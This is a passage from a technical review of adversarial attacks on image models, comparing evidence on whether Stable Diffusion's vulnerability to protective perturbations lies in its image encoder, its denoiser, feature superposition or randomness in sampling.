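PGD found almost this change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. That agreement isn't strong evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network and holds with or without overlap. The control experiments are more informative. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the layer kept at two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 to 11.1 per cent as the number of classes rose from two to eight.

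Overlap also affected how often attacks made for one network worked on another. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. The rate was 98 per cent when strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

The results for real images are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final decision. With two dimensions, attacks disturbed the scores of uninvolved classes in the pattern that the overlaps predicted, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. But widening the layer did little for robustness against a budget of 2/255:

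| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these accuracies to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The accuracies are also evidence against overlap between classes as the main cause. The overlap fell to a fifth, but the attack still succeeded on 80 to 85 per cent of the images that the network had classified correctly. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control. The team claims only that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

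### Would an image generator suffer from the same interference?

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues is more like part of an image generator than a classifier, because it compresses its input and is trained to restore it, as the image encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model are. Evenly spread overlap would also make the compressed version, the hidden vector $h$, easier to move. In the example with 100 features, a change of length $B$ to the input can move $h$ by up to $2.24B$, compared with at most $B$ if no features overlap.

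If Stable Diffusion's encoder stored one evenly spread feature for each of the 48 pixel values behind every number in the latent, the same formula would give a factor of $\sqrt{48}$, or about 7, which is not far from the tenfold stretching that Xue and colleagues measured. But nobody has counted the encoder's features, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The attacker also can change features only by changing pixels, and the encoder's many nonlinear layers determine which combinations of features those pixels can change.

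Compression doesn't guarantee superposition either. When Bereska and colleagues compressed small networks that sort or reverse sequences, the networks lost accuracy instead of storing more than about one feature per unit, probably because these tasks use the same features on nearly every input. An image encoder has to record properties such as brightness and colour for every part of every photograph, so it may give those their own directions. Particular textures and edges are absent from most places, so they are more likely to share directions.

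Superposition doesn't easily explain why Xue and colleagues could disrupt the encoder but not the denoiser. Stevinson and colleagues consider superposition normal in widely used networks, and the denoiser has to represent many kinds of objects and styles. It should therefore be vulnerable too, unless its features overlap less than the encoder's or the added noise interferes with the attack.

The text encoder almost certainly has overlapping directions, since its vocabulary has about 65 tokens for each of its 768 dimensions. But an attacker limited to whole tokens can't change every feature slightly. Overlap is also symmetric, so in Stevinson and colleagues' linear formula, the best push from "human" to "robot" is the exact reverse of the best push back, and equally effective. Overlap alone therefore can't explain Shahgir and colleagues' one-sided results.

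All the attack experiments on superposition described here used toy models or classifiers. Bereska and colleagues say their measure still needs testing on diffusion models, among other systems. A less prominent paper may have tested a generator, but the closest result so far comes from an exploratory study by Stevinson and colleagues. They attacked the image encoder of a CLIP model, the counterpart of the kind of text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses. When they replaced one layer's activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, accuracy under attack rose from zero to only between 1 and 11 per cent, depending on the layer. The autoencoder's features therefore preserve most of the attack's effect, but this doesn't show that their overlap causes it.

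Researchers could test this directly on the image encoder alone, by training autoencoders that differ only in latent size and checking whether the smaller latents have more overlap and are easier to attack. Fort's dimension-counting account predicts the same result, however, because a smaller latent gives the attacker more pixel values for each latent number to be controlled. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the latent size fixed and vary how many kinds of texture and object the training images contain, much as Stevinson and colleagues kept two dimensions and added classes. The ratio of pixel values to latent numbers would then stay the same, so if vulnerability still rose with overlap, that would favour superposition.

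## The image encoder as the weak point

Attacks on input images may succeed because the image encoder magnifies small pixel changes before the rest of the generator processes the image. The denoiser then works normally, but on a latent that no longer represents the photograph. In 2023, Xue and colleagues argued that this happens in Stable Diffusion, and their experiments are good evidence that attacks on image editing work mainly through the encoder. The experiments don't show why training produces an encoder so sensitive to small changes.

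### Early attacks on autoencoders

Researchers were attacking variational autoencoders (VAEs) years before Stable Diffusion existed. The encoder of a VAE outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the latent, and then draws the latent at random:

$$z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,n$$

Here $n$ is normally distributed noise. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and uses a penalty, called the KL term, on latent distributions that differ from the standard normal distribution.

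In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) searched for a small distortion that would give one picture nearly the same latent distribution as another, so that the VAE's decoder would rebuild the second picture instead of the first. Their networks were small, with 20 latent dimensions for handwritten digits and 100 for photographs of house numbers. Distortions of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the reconstructions.

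Tabacof and colleagues found that the reconstruction approached the target almost in proportion to the distortion, until the latents of the distorted image and the target matched. They had hoped to find a sudden jump, where a slightly larger distortion would flip the output. Classifiers did show such a jump, but only because their last step converts scores into probabilities. The scores also changed in proportion to the distortion. The researchers took this as support for the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. The result is evidence that these autoencoders respond fairly linearly, but not that they respond steeply.

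Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, attacked VAEs trained on digits, house numbers and celebrity faces, and had more success than Tabacof and colleagues. One of their attacks matched latents, as PhotoGuard later did with Stable Diffusion. Another went through the decoder and matched the reconstruction to the target's. Tabacof and colleagues had also tried to attack the output directly, but had only blurred it. Kos and colleagues thought that this failed attack sounded much like their own successful one, so the failure may have been due to a flaw in the earlier attack.

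### A guaranteed safe distance

A classifier has a natural safety margin, the distance an image can move before its label changes. A VAE has none, because any change to the input alters the reconstruction slightly, and the random draw alters it even when the input stays the same. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore proposed a criterion that allows for both. A model $f$ is $r$-robust to a perturbation $\delta$ if its output is more likely than not to stay within a distance $r$ of the original output:

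$$P\left(\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le r\right)>P\left(\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2>r\right)$$

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, replaced "more likely than not" with any chosen probability $p$ and worked out how large a perturbation can be before the guarantee fails. When $\sigma$ is the same for every image, the safe distance $R$ satisfies

$$R\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt{(1-p)\left(r/\lambda_{\mathcal D}\right)^2-4\|\sigma\|_2^2}}{\lambda_{\mathcal E}}$$

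The Lipschitz constant $\lambda_{\mathcal D}$ is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch a distance. Dividing $r$ by it converts the permitted change in the picture into a permitted change in the latent. The factor $1-p$ shrinks this permitted change when the user demands more certainty. The next term subtracts the part that the random draws use up. The constant $\lambda_{\mathcal E}$ is the corresponding factor for the encoder's mean, and dividing by it converts what is left into a distance between input images.

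If $r$ is 4, $\lambda_{\mathcal D}$ is 2, $p$ is one half and $\|\sigma\|_2$ is 0.5, the square root is 1 and the safe distance is $1/\lambda_{\mathcal E}$. An encoder that stretches ten times as much therefore has a tenth of the safe distance. If $\|\sigma\|_2$ rises above 0.71, the expression under the root becomes negative and the formula no longer gives a guaranteed safe distance.

We can apply the same formula to a protected photograph with a perturbation of 8 brightness levels at every pixel, a negligible $\sigma$ and a probability of one half. If both Lipschitz constants are 1, the reconstruction will change by at most about 11 levels per pixel (root-mean-square). If the encoder's constant is 10 instead, the limit rises to 113 levels, which allows a completely different picture. This doesn't prove that such an encoder is weak, because real perturbations may never reach the worst case.

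The two teams seem to disagree about whether noisier encoding is safer. In the bound of Camuto and colleagues, the smallest $\sigma$ multiplies the safe distance, so more noise appears safer, whereas in the formula above more noise is always worse. Part of the difference is that Barrett and colleagues compare two random reconstructions, so the noise in both counts toward the allowed difference, while Camuto and colleagues compare a random reconstruction with a fixed one. Noise helps in the latter bound by making the original and perturbed latents harder to tell apart, but only while most reconstructions of the untouched image still fall within $r$.

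On handwritten digits, Barrett and colleagues found that the networks' Lipschitz constants, which limit how much they can stretch differences between inputs, affected the estimated margin much more than the noise level $\sigma$ did. They also trained VAEs with capped Lipschitz constants, and these withstood attacks that ruined a standard VAE's reconstructions. This is direct evidence that limiting stretching makes an autoencoder more robust. Because they capped the encoder and decoder together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

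### From pixels to latent to edited picture

Stable Diffusion's encoder is much larger than these, and its latent goes to a denoiser before the decoder turns it into a picture. Xue and colleagues asked which stage an attack disrupts. They perturbed a total of 600 anime pictures, artworks, landscapes and portraits, using 100 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

In the first test, the largest change to any number in the latent was up to ten times the largest change to any pixel, on a common scale. All three attacks measured, AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, changed the latent much more than the pixels. AdvDM is meant to raise the denoiser's error, but changing the latent turned out to be the easiest way to do that.

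The tenfold change is less extreme than it sounds, because most of it could come from packing the perturbation into fewer numbers, without much stretching in the sense of the Lipschitz constant. The encoder packs 48 pixel values into each latent number. If a perturbation changes every pixel value by $e$ and the encoder preserves its overall length, the typical latent number has to move by $\sqrt{48}\,e$, or about $7e$. The exact share depends on how the pixel and latent scales were matched. A simple linear encoder that kept one direction in 48 would discard most of a random perturbation, but an attacker can put the whole change into the directions that the encoder keeps.

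Next, they decoded the attacked latents without running the denoiser. The decoded pictures already had the flaws seen in the edited ones: chaotic colours with AdvDM, and the target's pattern with PhotoGuard and Mist. So the damage was present before the first denoising step. The evidence consists of sample pictures, though, and a light edit keeps much of the latent, so some resemblance would be expected even if the denoiser had added to the damage.

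In the third test, Xue and colleagues attacked the latent directly. The denoiser's predictions remained sensible, even though the attack's budget was nearly ten times the one for pixels. Edited pictures still resembled the attacked latent at much larger budgets. Xue and colleagues suggest that the random noise in the denoiser's input protects it. The same kind of attack also failed on a pixel-space diffusion model, which has no encoder. Other researchers, however, have blamed the denoiser for the weakness.

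A change they made to save computation provides further evidence. For a single draw of noise, the gradient of the denoiser loss is proportional to

$$(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)\;\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}\;\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}$$

The first factor is the denoiser's current error, the second shows how its prediction responds to a change in the latent, and the third shows how the latent responds to the pixels. Xue and colleagues dropped the second factor, which is expensive to compute. This halved the memory and time the attack needed and barely changed the results, shown here as FID after edits of increasing strength:

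| Perturbation | Light edit | Medium edit | Strong edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 73 | 84 |
| AdvDM, raising the error | 252 | 254 | 297 |
| The same, without the denoiser's response | 243 | 257 | 299 |
| AdvDM, lowering the error | 199 | 211 | 221 |
| PhotoGuard | 342 | 369 | 375 |

An attack can therefore succeed without information about the directions in which the denoiser is sensitive. PhotoGuard doesn't use the denoiser, and it moved the edited pictures furthest from the originals. Unlike the result of the failed attack on the latent, these results don't depend on whether anyone has found a good way to attack the denoiser.

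### Raising the error and lowering it

Perturbations that lower a diffusion model's error also protect a photograph, by blurring the edited picture, although researchers often describe attacks on these models as maximizing the error. In Xue and colleagues' tests, these perturbations roughly tripled FID compared with no perturbation. In a survey of 53 people, a faster version of the error-lowering attack scored 4.34 out of 5 for strength of protection, compared with 3.23 for PhotoGuard and 2.03 for ordinary AdvDM.

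They propose a different interpretation of the loss. Up to a weighting, the gradient they use is that of a measure of how far the noisy latent's distribution is from the distribution the model has learned. Raising the loss therefore makes the latent less like those of ordinary pictures, while lowering it makes the latent more typical. In a simplified case where the model has memorized its training images perfectly, lowering the loss pulls the picture towards the average of those images, and an average of many pictures is blurry.

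Both attacks move the latent away from the one that encodes the photograph, and this shift, rather than the size of the error, seems to spoil the edit. But raising the error protected images well against textual inversion, while lowering it gave little protection, so the direction in which the latent moves also matters when someone trains on the images.

### The encoder's second output

Most protective perturbations target the mean $\mu$, but Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *VOID* that the standard deviation $\sigma$ is an easier target. They report Lipschitz constants for both outputs of five encoders, including some from newer models than most of this research uses. The constants for $\mu$ and $\sigma$ were 0.67 and 5.59 in Stable Diffusion 1, 0.63 and 6.10 in Stable Diffusion 3, and 0.86 and 3.95 in SDXL. On average, $\sigma$ was about eight times as sensitive as $\mu$.

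They built an attack that makes $\sigma$ as large as possible, so that the random draw overwhelms the content of the image. A second loss weakens the prompt's influence on the denoiser. With perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a budget of 8/255, the attack reached an average FID of 365 across six kinds of editing and fine-tuning. The best of 24 earlier methods reached 113, and random noise reached 14. The low score for random noise quantifies the difference between chosen and random changes, which Liang and Wu had shown only in sample pictures.

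The attack also kept working when the editing process added so much noise that little of the photograph should have survived. At step 900, near the noisy end of the process, it still scored 306, while two leading earlier methods fell to 10 or less. A very large $\sigma$ would explain this, because the corrupted latent could still dominate after the mixing step shrank it. But the second loss may also have helped, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the encoder.

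Qiu and colleagues conclude from the constants below 1 that the mean output weakens perturbations. This seems to contradict Xue and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. If the constant of 0.67 refers to overall length, the packing described above would still let a typical latent number move nearly five times as much as each pixel ($0.67 \times \sqrt{48} \approx 4.6$).

Another figure in *VOID* suggests that the mean output may move even further. Latents protected by earlier methods had an average similarity of about 0.65 to the originals, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that the model can still recognize the person or object. If that is a cosine similarity and the change is at right angles to the original latent, the change is about 1.2 times as long as the latent itself. In pixels, a perturbation of 8/255 is about an eighth as large as the variation in a photograph's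 brightness, if that variation is a quarter of the full range. Relative to the signal, the perturbation has therefore grown roughly ninefold, close to what Xue and colleagues found. This rough calculation makes a strict limit below 1 hard to believe. The constants may describe typical changes rather than the worst ones.

Camuto and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in small VAEs trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. When they let an attack act through only one of the encoder's two outputs, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, most of the damage came through $\mu$. The difference may come from training. In a standard VAE, the KL term discourages a $\sigma$ much above 1, but Stable Diffusion's developers gave that term a weight of only about one millionth. Training for accurate reconstruction still keeps $\sigma$ small on ordinary images, but almost nothing in the loss limits it on unusual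 ones.

### Weaknesses that attacks fail to find

An autoencoder can also look robust because the attack on it has stalled. Gradients travel backwards through a network one layer at a time, and a layer that nearly erases some directions of its input also nearly erases the gradient along them. If ten layers each halve the signal in one direction, about a thousandth of it is left. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a uniformly smaller gradient would not weaken the attack. But when some directions fade much more than others, the faded ones have almost no effect on the attack's steps.

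Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, looked for such layers in five autoencoders and designed an attack to compensate for them. It maximizes

$$D_{\text{out}}\,\sum_k D_k$$

where $D_{\text{out}}$ is the change in the reconstruction and $D_k$ is the change in the output of layer $k$. Because the two parts are multiplied, the intermediate layers still supply a usable gradient when the one from the final output has faded, and the change in the reconstruction determines how much weight it gets.

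The gains were largest where the theory predicted. The attack caused 38 to 57 per cent more distortion than the best earlier attack on NVAE, a large VAE with many layers that nearly erase some directions. For DiffAE, an autoencoder with a diffusion decoder and one badly affected layer, the gain was 14 to 16 per cent. Two models without such layers showed little or no gain. A third, TC-VAE, showed a gain of up to 13 per cent despite lacking them, so the method must help in some other way too. Adding up the changes in the layers without multiplying by the change in the reconstruction gave a weaker attack.

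These results cast some doubt on the early finding that autoencoders resist attack much better than classifiers. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues didn't test Stable Diffusion's encoder, but a better attack might move its latent further, so the magnification Xue and colleagues measured is a lower limit. A better attack might also succeed against the denoiser, since the one that failed relied on gradients that Xue and colleagues described as weak and unstable.

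### Why would training produce such an encoder?

A fragile encoder would explain where the perturbation grows, but not why training made the encoder so sensitive to changes that people hardly see. The general explanations for adversarial attacks on classifiers could each explain part of this sensitivity.

Linearity explains why chosen changes affect the encoder more than random ones, provided its response is nearly proportional to the size of the change. Tabacof and colleagues measured such a response, but only in small autoencoders. Xue and colleagues used a fixed pixel budget, so their results can't show whether Stable Diffusion's encoder responds in the same way. Linearity also doesn't explain why the encoder is much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

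Fragile features could explain those directions. An encoder has to record faint details such as skin texture if the decoder is to restore them, and it may give them as much room in the latent as the main shapes. For example, if a linear encoder scales every pattern it stores to the same typical size, and one pattern normally varies by 50 brightness levels while another varies by 1, then changing each pattern by one level moves the second's latent number 50 times as far as the first's. Even under the theory of non-robust features, faint patterns contribute little to the reconstruction error, but once the encoder stores them, they can become the easiest way to move the latent. None of the autoencoder studies described here tests whether the directions that attacks use carry such detail.

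Superposition would add to the stretching if the encoder stored many textures in overlapping directions. These studies don't measure overlap either, and we can't infer it from the size of the magnification, because packing alone and evenly spread overlap can both produce a factor of about seven.

The KL term is the only candidate that researchers have tested by changing the training and observing the result. Camuto and Willetts (2022), in *Variational Autoencoders*, showed mathematically and in experiments that a heavier KL term makes both encoder and decoder smoother, so their outputs fluctuate less rapidly as the input changes. They controlled the encoder's Lipschitz constant separately by adding random noise to the training images. Camuto and colleagues likewise found that VAEs with larger $\sigma$ and gentler slopes usually had larger safe distances, and that training methods that strengthen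 parts of the KL term encourage both properties.

Stable Diffusion's tiny KL weight is therefore a plausible reason for its encoder's sensitivity. Its developers wanted sharp reconstructions, and a heavier penalty tends to blur them. Researchers could train copies of the autoencoder that differ only in this weight, then compare how far the same attack moves each latent relative to its normal variation. If the latents moved less as the weight rose, part of the encoder's sensitivity would be a result of favoring sharp reconstructions.

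## Whether the denoiser is robust or only poorly attacked

If attacks on photographs work mainly by distorting the image encoder's output, they should fail on a pixel-space diffusion model, which has no encoder. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) found that they do fail, and concluded that the diffusion process itself is robust. But an earlier study had named the denoiser as the most vulnerable part of Stable Diffusion, and a later one used a different kind of attack to spoil edits made by pixel-space models. Together, the experiments suggest that the denoiser is much more stable than the encoder, but less stable than the failed attacks implied.

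### The same attack on latent and pixel-space models

Xue and Chen perturbed pictures with PGD to raise the noise-prediction error of six models, then had each model edit them. In the latent models the gradient passed through the image encoder, while in the pixel-space models the same loss applied directly to the noisy picture. The table leaves out Stable Diffusion 1.4, which gave almost the same results as 1.5. SSIM measures how closely an edited picture matches the structure of the original, with 1 for a perfect match.

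| Model | Type | FID, no attack | FID, 4/255 | FID, 16/255 | SSIM, no attack | SSIM, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent | 45 | 113 | 226 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| DiT | latent | 131 | 167 | 220 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixel-space | 109 | 109 | 110 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixel-space | 186 | 187 | 188 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixel-space | 85 | 87 | 86 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

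A perturbation budget of 4/255 more than doubled FID for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while four times that budget changed FID by no more than 2 points for any pixel-space model. The weakness remained in DiT, which uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder but has a transformer as its denoiser instead of a U-Net.

Two more elaborate attacks also failed on the pixel-space models, although the evidence is sample pictures. One of these attacks computes gradients back through the whole editing process. A workshop version of the paper, retitled *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, also tests adaptive attacks.

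The attacks had some effect on the pixel-space models. SSIM fell by 0.09 for Guided Diffusion and 0.08 for the second stage of DeepFloyd IF, though some of that drop may just be the perturbation remaining in the edited picture. FID can miss changes of this kind because it compares whole collections of pictures.

The result for DeepFloyd's second stage is also weaker evidence than it looks. This stage works at 256 by 256 pixels and takes a 64 by 64 version of the same picture as a guide. Xue and Chen perturbed the large picture but left the small one clean, so the model always had an undamaged copy to work from. Guided Diffusion and DeepFloyd's first stage had no such guide, so their results are better evidence. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

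### A study that blames the denoiser

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by attacking Stable Diffusion 1.5 one component at a time. For each component $m$, they looked for a perturbed image that moved that component's output as far as possible from its usual value:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.1}\ \|f^{m}(x+\delta,p)-f^{m}(x,p)\|_2$$

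Here $p$ is the prompt and $f^m$ is the output of component $m$. The budget of 0.1 is about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack ran for 15 steps. One measure of the edited pictures was CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits the prompt. SSIM in this table compares each edited picture with the edit of the unperturbed photograph.

| Component attacked | CLIP score | SSIM | FID |
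|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 1.00 | 168 |
| None, random noise added | 34.2 | 0.20 | 179 |
| Image encoder | 33.8 | 0.23 | 173 |
| Denoiser: ResNet modules | 29.9 | 0.08 | 206 |
| Denoiser: self-attention | 32.4 | 0.11 | 206 |
| Denoiser: cross-attention | 34.5 | 0.25 | 171 |
| Decoder | 34.1 | 0.22 | 184 |

The ResNet modules are the denoiser's convolutional blocks. Attacking them did the most damage, and Zhang and colleagues called them the most vulnerable component in the diffusion model.

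However, they perturbed pixels in every case. A perturbation aimed at the ResNet modules still had to pass through the image encoder, which could magnify it. The experiment therefore shows which component's output makes the best target, but not which component would fail if the others were protected. Xue and Chen removed the encoder, and the attack stopped working. Both findings can be true, because the encoder may provide most of the attack's strength even if the denoiser's internal features are the best target.

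The two groups also used different losses. Xue and Chen mostly tried to increase the error in the denoiser's final noise prediction, whereas Zhang and colleagues disturbed features inside the network. A pixel-space model might resist the first kind of attack and still be vulnerable to the second.

The encoder's low score in the component study is hard to accept. Attacking the encoder did little more damage than adding random noise, and less as measured by FID and SSIM. Yet PhotoGuard, which attacks only the encoder, badly damaged the edited pictures in Xue and colleagues' tests. The component study's encoder attack was probably weak, perhaps because it took so few steps and had no target image. If so, the ranking of components partly reflects how strong each attack was.

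The ranking also varies by model and task. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, attacks on the encoder and the denoiser raised FID almost equally, from 202 to about 218 and 217 respectively. When the task was to repaint part of a picture, attacking the encoder lowered the CLIP score slightly more than attacking the ResNet modules did, to 33.0 compared with 33.4.

Zhang and colleagues also fixed the random seed throughout, so their attack may have adapted to the same noise that the model later used for editing. Someone protecting a photograph can't know that noise in advance.

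### Does training on noise make a denoiser robust?

Xue and Chen attribute the robustness of pixel-space models to training on images with every level of random noise. A small perturbation mixed with more random noise shouldn't easily fool a denoiser trained this way.

This can't be the whole explanation, since Goodfellow and colleagues' classifiers remained fragile after training on noise. A denoiser does differ from a classifier in one way, since its input also contains fresh noise when people use it. But that noise hides a perturbation less well than one might expect. The perturbation shifts the noisy image along one particular direction, and the size of the shift, in standard deviations of the noise along that direction, is

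$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\|\delta\|_2$$

Suppose that a 256 by 256 colour image has pixel values from −1 to 1, and that every value changes by 16/255 of the brightness range. The perturbation then has a length of about 56. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is one half, the noise at each pixel is typically eight times as large as the perturbation, and a person would not see the perturbation. But along the perturbation's direction, the shift is 56 standard deviations of the noise. To reduce the shift to one standard deviation, $\bar\alpha_t$ would have to fall to about 0.0003, which would leave the photograph at less than 2 per cent of its original strength.

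The noise doesn't erase the perturbation, so the denoiser could in principle respond to it. Whether it does depends on what it has learned. A good denoiser keeps patterns that are plausible in a photograph and removes the rest, so it should remove a perturbation that looks like noise but may keep one that looks like part of the picture.

### A working attack on pixel-space models

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, built an attack of the second kind. They tested it mainly on pixel-space models trained on churches, cats and celebrity faces, using 30 pictures for each model. They also attacked DeepFloyd IF.

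Their attack ignores the final noise prediction. It adds the same noise to the original picture and the perturbed one, passes both through the denoiser, and pushes apart the features in the middle of the network. To measure the gap, it treats each set of features as normally distributed, with means $\mu$ and $\mu'$ and covariances $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$, and computes the 2-Wasserstein distance:

$$W_2^2=\|\mu-\mu'\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2\left(\Sigma'^{1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma'^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

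This is larger when the features have different averages or vary in different ways.

The attack's budget is also unusual. It limits the distance between the perturbed picture and the original in the internal layers of an image classifier, a rough measure of how similar the two look to a person. It sets no per-pixel limit such as 16/255. The full version of the attack also searches over the latents of a separate autoencoder and decodes the result, which favours changes that resemble natural image content over pixel noise.

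An attack succeeds if the model's edit of the perturbed picture differs from its edit of the original. Shih and colleagues made both edits with the same random seed and compared them by SSIM, two other measures of similarity between pictures, and a score based on CLIP. By these measures, their attack changed the edits more than the usual attacks on the noise-prediction error did, even though those attacks altered the picture more visibly. The choice of loss therefore affects how well an attack works, and the failure of the usual attacks doesn't show that the denoiser is stable.

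It is less clear that the attack contradicts Xue and Chen on their own terms. Without a limit on each pixel, it may make changes that a budget of 16/255 would forbid. If it alters the content of the picture, a perfectly stable model would also produce a different edit, because it would be editing a different picture. A fairer measure would divide the difference between the edits by the difference between the inputs:

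$$A=\frac{d\big(\mathrm{edit}(x+\delta),\,\mathrm{edit}(x)\big)}{d(x+\delta,\,x)}$$

If $A$ is near 1, the model has passed the change on at about the same size, while a value well above 1 means the model has magnified it.

One of Shih and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the size of the change also matters. Combining the usual error-raising loss with their own limit on visible change spoiled the edits more than their attack did, but it also damaged the input picture much more. In their slides, they conclude that pixel-space models resist "pixel-level" perturbations but not "perceptual-level" ones. This is consistent with the idea that a denoiser removes what looks like noise and keeps what looks like content.

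### Fresh noise and weak attacks

An attack can also fail because the attacker has no useful gradient. Editing a photograph involves random noise at the start, and some sampling methods also use it at every later step. The best attack direction changes with each draw of the noise.

Suppose, for example, the standard deviation of a pixel's gradient across draws is ten times its mean. A single draw then gives the correct sign only 54 per cent of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 62 per cent, and averaging 100 raises it to 84 per cent. An attack that uses few draws will therefore look weak even if the model is fragile.

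If $n$ stands for all the random numbers in one edit and $L$ for the damage, there are two different limits on what an attacker can do:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{n}\,L(x+\delta,n)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{n}\,\max_{\delta}\,L(x+\delta,n)$$

On the left, one perturbation has to work for noise that the attacker can't predict. On the right, the attacker knows the noise and makes a new perturbation for each draw. A real attack on unknown noise may fall well short of even the left side. A failed attack could therefore mean that the search was poor, that the randomness protects the image, or that the denoiser would be stable even without randomness.

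Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, distinguished between these possibilities for image classifiers. In the systems they studied, a pixel-space diffusion model adds noise to a picture and then removes it before a classifier labels the result. Researchers had usually attributed these systems' robustness to the noise washing out the perturbation.

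On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the classifier alone got 95 per cent of pictures right without an attack and none under attack. With a diffusion model in front of it, accuracy depended heavily on how hard the attacker tried:

| Attack | DiffPure | A smaller diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 86% |
| 20 steps, one draw of noise per step | 69% | 60% |
| 20 steps, ten draws per step | 56% | 47% |
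| 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 49% | 41% |

A stronger attack lowered the apparent robustness of the same DiffPure model by 20 percentage points. Earlier testing had missed adversarial examples that the stronger attack found, and a still stronger attack might lower the figure again.

They then gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the model would use, and the defence lost most of its robustness. If the added noise had been washing out the perturbation, knowing it in advance should have made little difference, because the model still added just as much.

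Liu and colleagues ran this test with two sampling methods. DDIM adds noise only at the start, while DDPM also adds it at every denoising step. When the attacker knew the starting noise, the DDIM version lost almost all its robustness. The DDPM version kept a significant part of its robustness, and lost most of it only when the attacker also knew the noise added in the later steps. This is strong evidence that most of the protection in these systems comes from randomness, including the noise added at each step. Further training on adversarial perturbations also made the diffusion models more robust when the attacker knew the noise, so ordinary training on random noise had left room for improvement.

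Randomness gives real protection if the attacker can't learn or control the random numbers. An artist who posts a perturbed painting can't choose the noise that a stranger's computer will draw, so the left side of the inequality matters to her. The right side shows whether the denoiser itself is stable, which matters for identifying the cause.

The result doesn't carry over directly to generated pictures. The classifier in these experiments was so fragile that a faint remnant of the perturbation could change its prediction. The diffusion model might let such a remnant through and still return a picture that looks normal. The experiments therefore show that a denoiser doesn't reliably remove tailored perturbations, but not that such perturbations could make it produce a ruined or unrelated picture.

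### Damping inside the network

In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause in the structure of the U-Net, a type of denoiser that shrinks the picture through a series of blocks and then enlarges it. At each size, a residual connection carries features directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

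They attacked the noise-prediction error of a pixel-space model and measured how much each block's output changed. Outputs hardly changed in the downsampling blocks and the middle of the network. The change peaked partway through the upsampling blocks, then shrank before the final output.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the residual connections might cause the fall after the peak. These connections bring in features from early layers, where the disturbance is still small, so mixing them in would dilute the disturbance. If a block gave equal weight to a disturbed input and an undisturbed one, it would halve the disturbance, and three such blocks in a row would leave an eighth.

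It is plausible that the residual connections damp the perturbation, but this explanation came from small-scale experiments that didn't alter the connections. Researchers could test it by running the network on a perturbed picture and replacing the features in one residual connection at a time with those from the clean picture, then doing the reverse. If the connections do the damping, feeding perturbed features through them should make the final prediction much worse. A pixel-space transformer without these long connections would provide another test.

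The pattern also helps explain why the attack by Shih and colleagues did better. They targeted the middle of the U-Net, which an attack on the final prediction had left almost undisturbed. The damping Yang and colleagues observed is therefore the network's response to one kind of attack, and other attacks may avoid it.

They also point out that light edits limit the possible damage. A diffusion model determines an image's layout at high noise levels and its fine texture at low ones. A light edit starts from a low noise level, where the photograph has already fixed the layout, so even a denoiser that makes large errors can spoil only the details. A test that uses light edits will therefore make any denoiser look robust.

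Their own attack on pixel-space models works within this limit. It adds two terms to the usual loss, one that increases fine detail in the model's predictions and one that makes the model respond similarly at different noise levels. To test it, they let a pixel-space model denoise perturbed photographs of faces, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results. The faces it generated had a likeness score (lower means better protection) of 0.61 on one dataset, compared with 0.64 for the best of four earlier methods. They accept that the attack can't distort the overall structure of a face.

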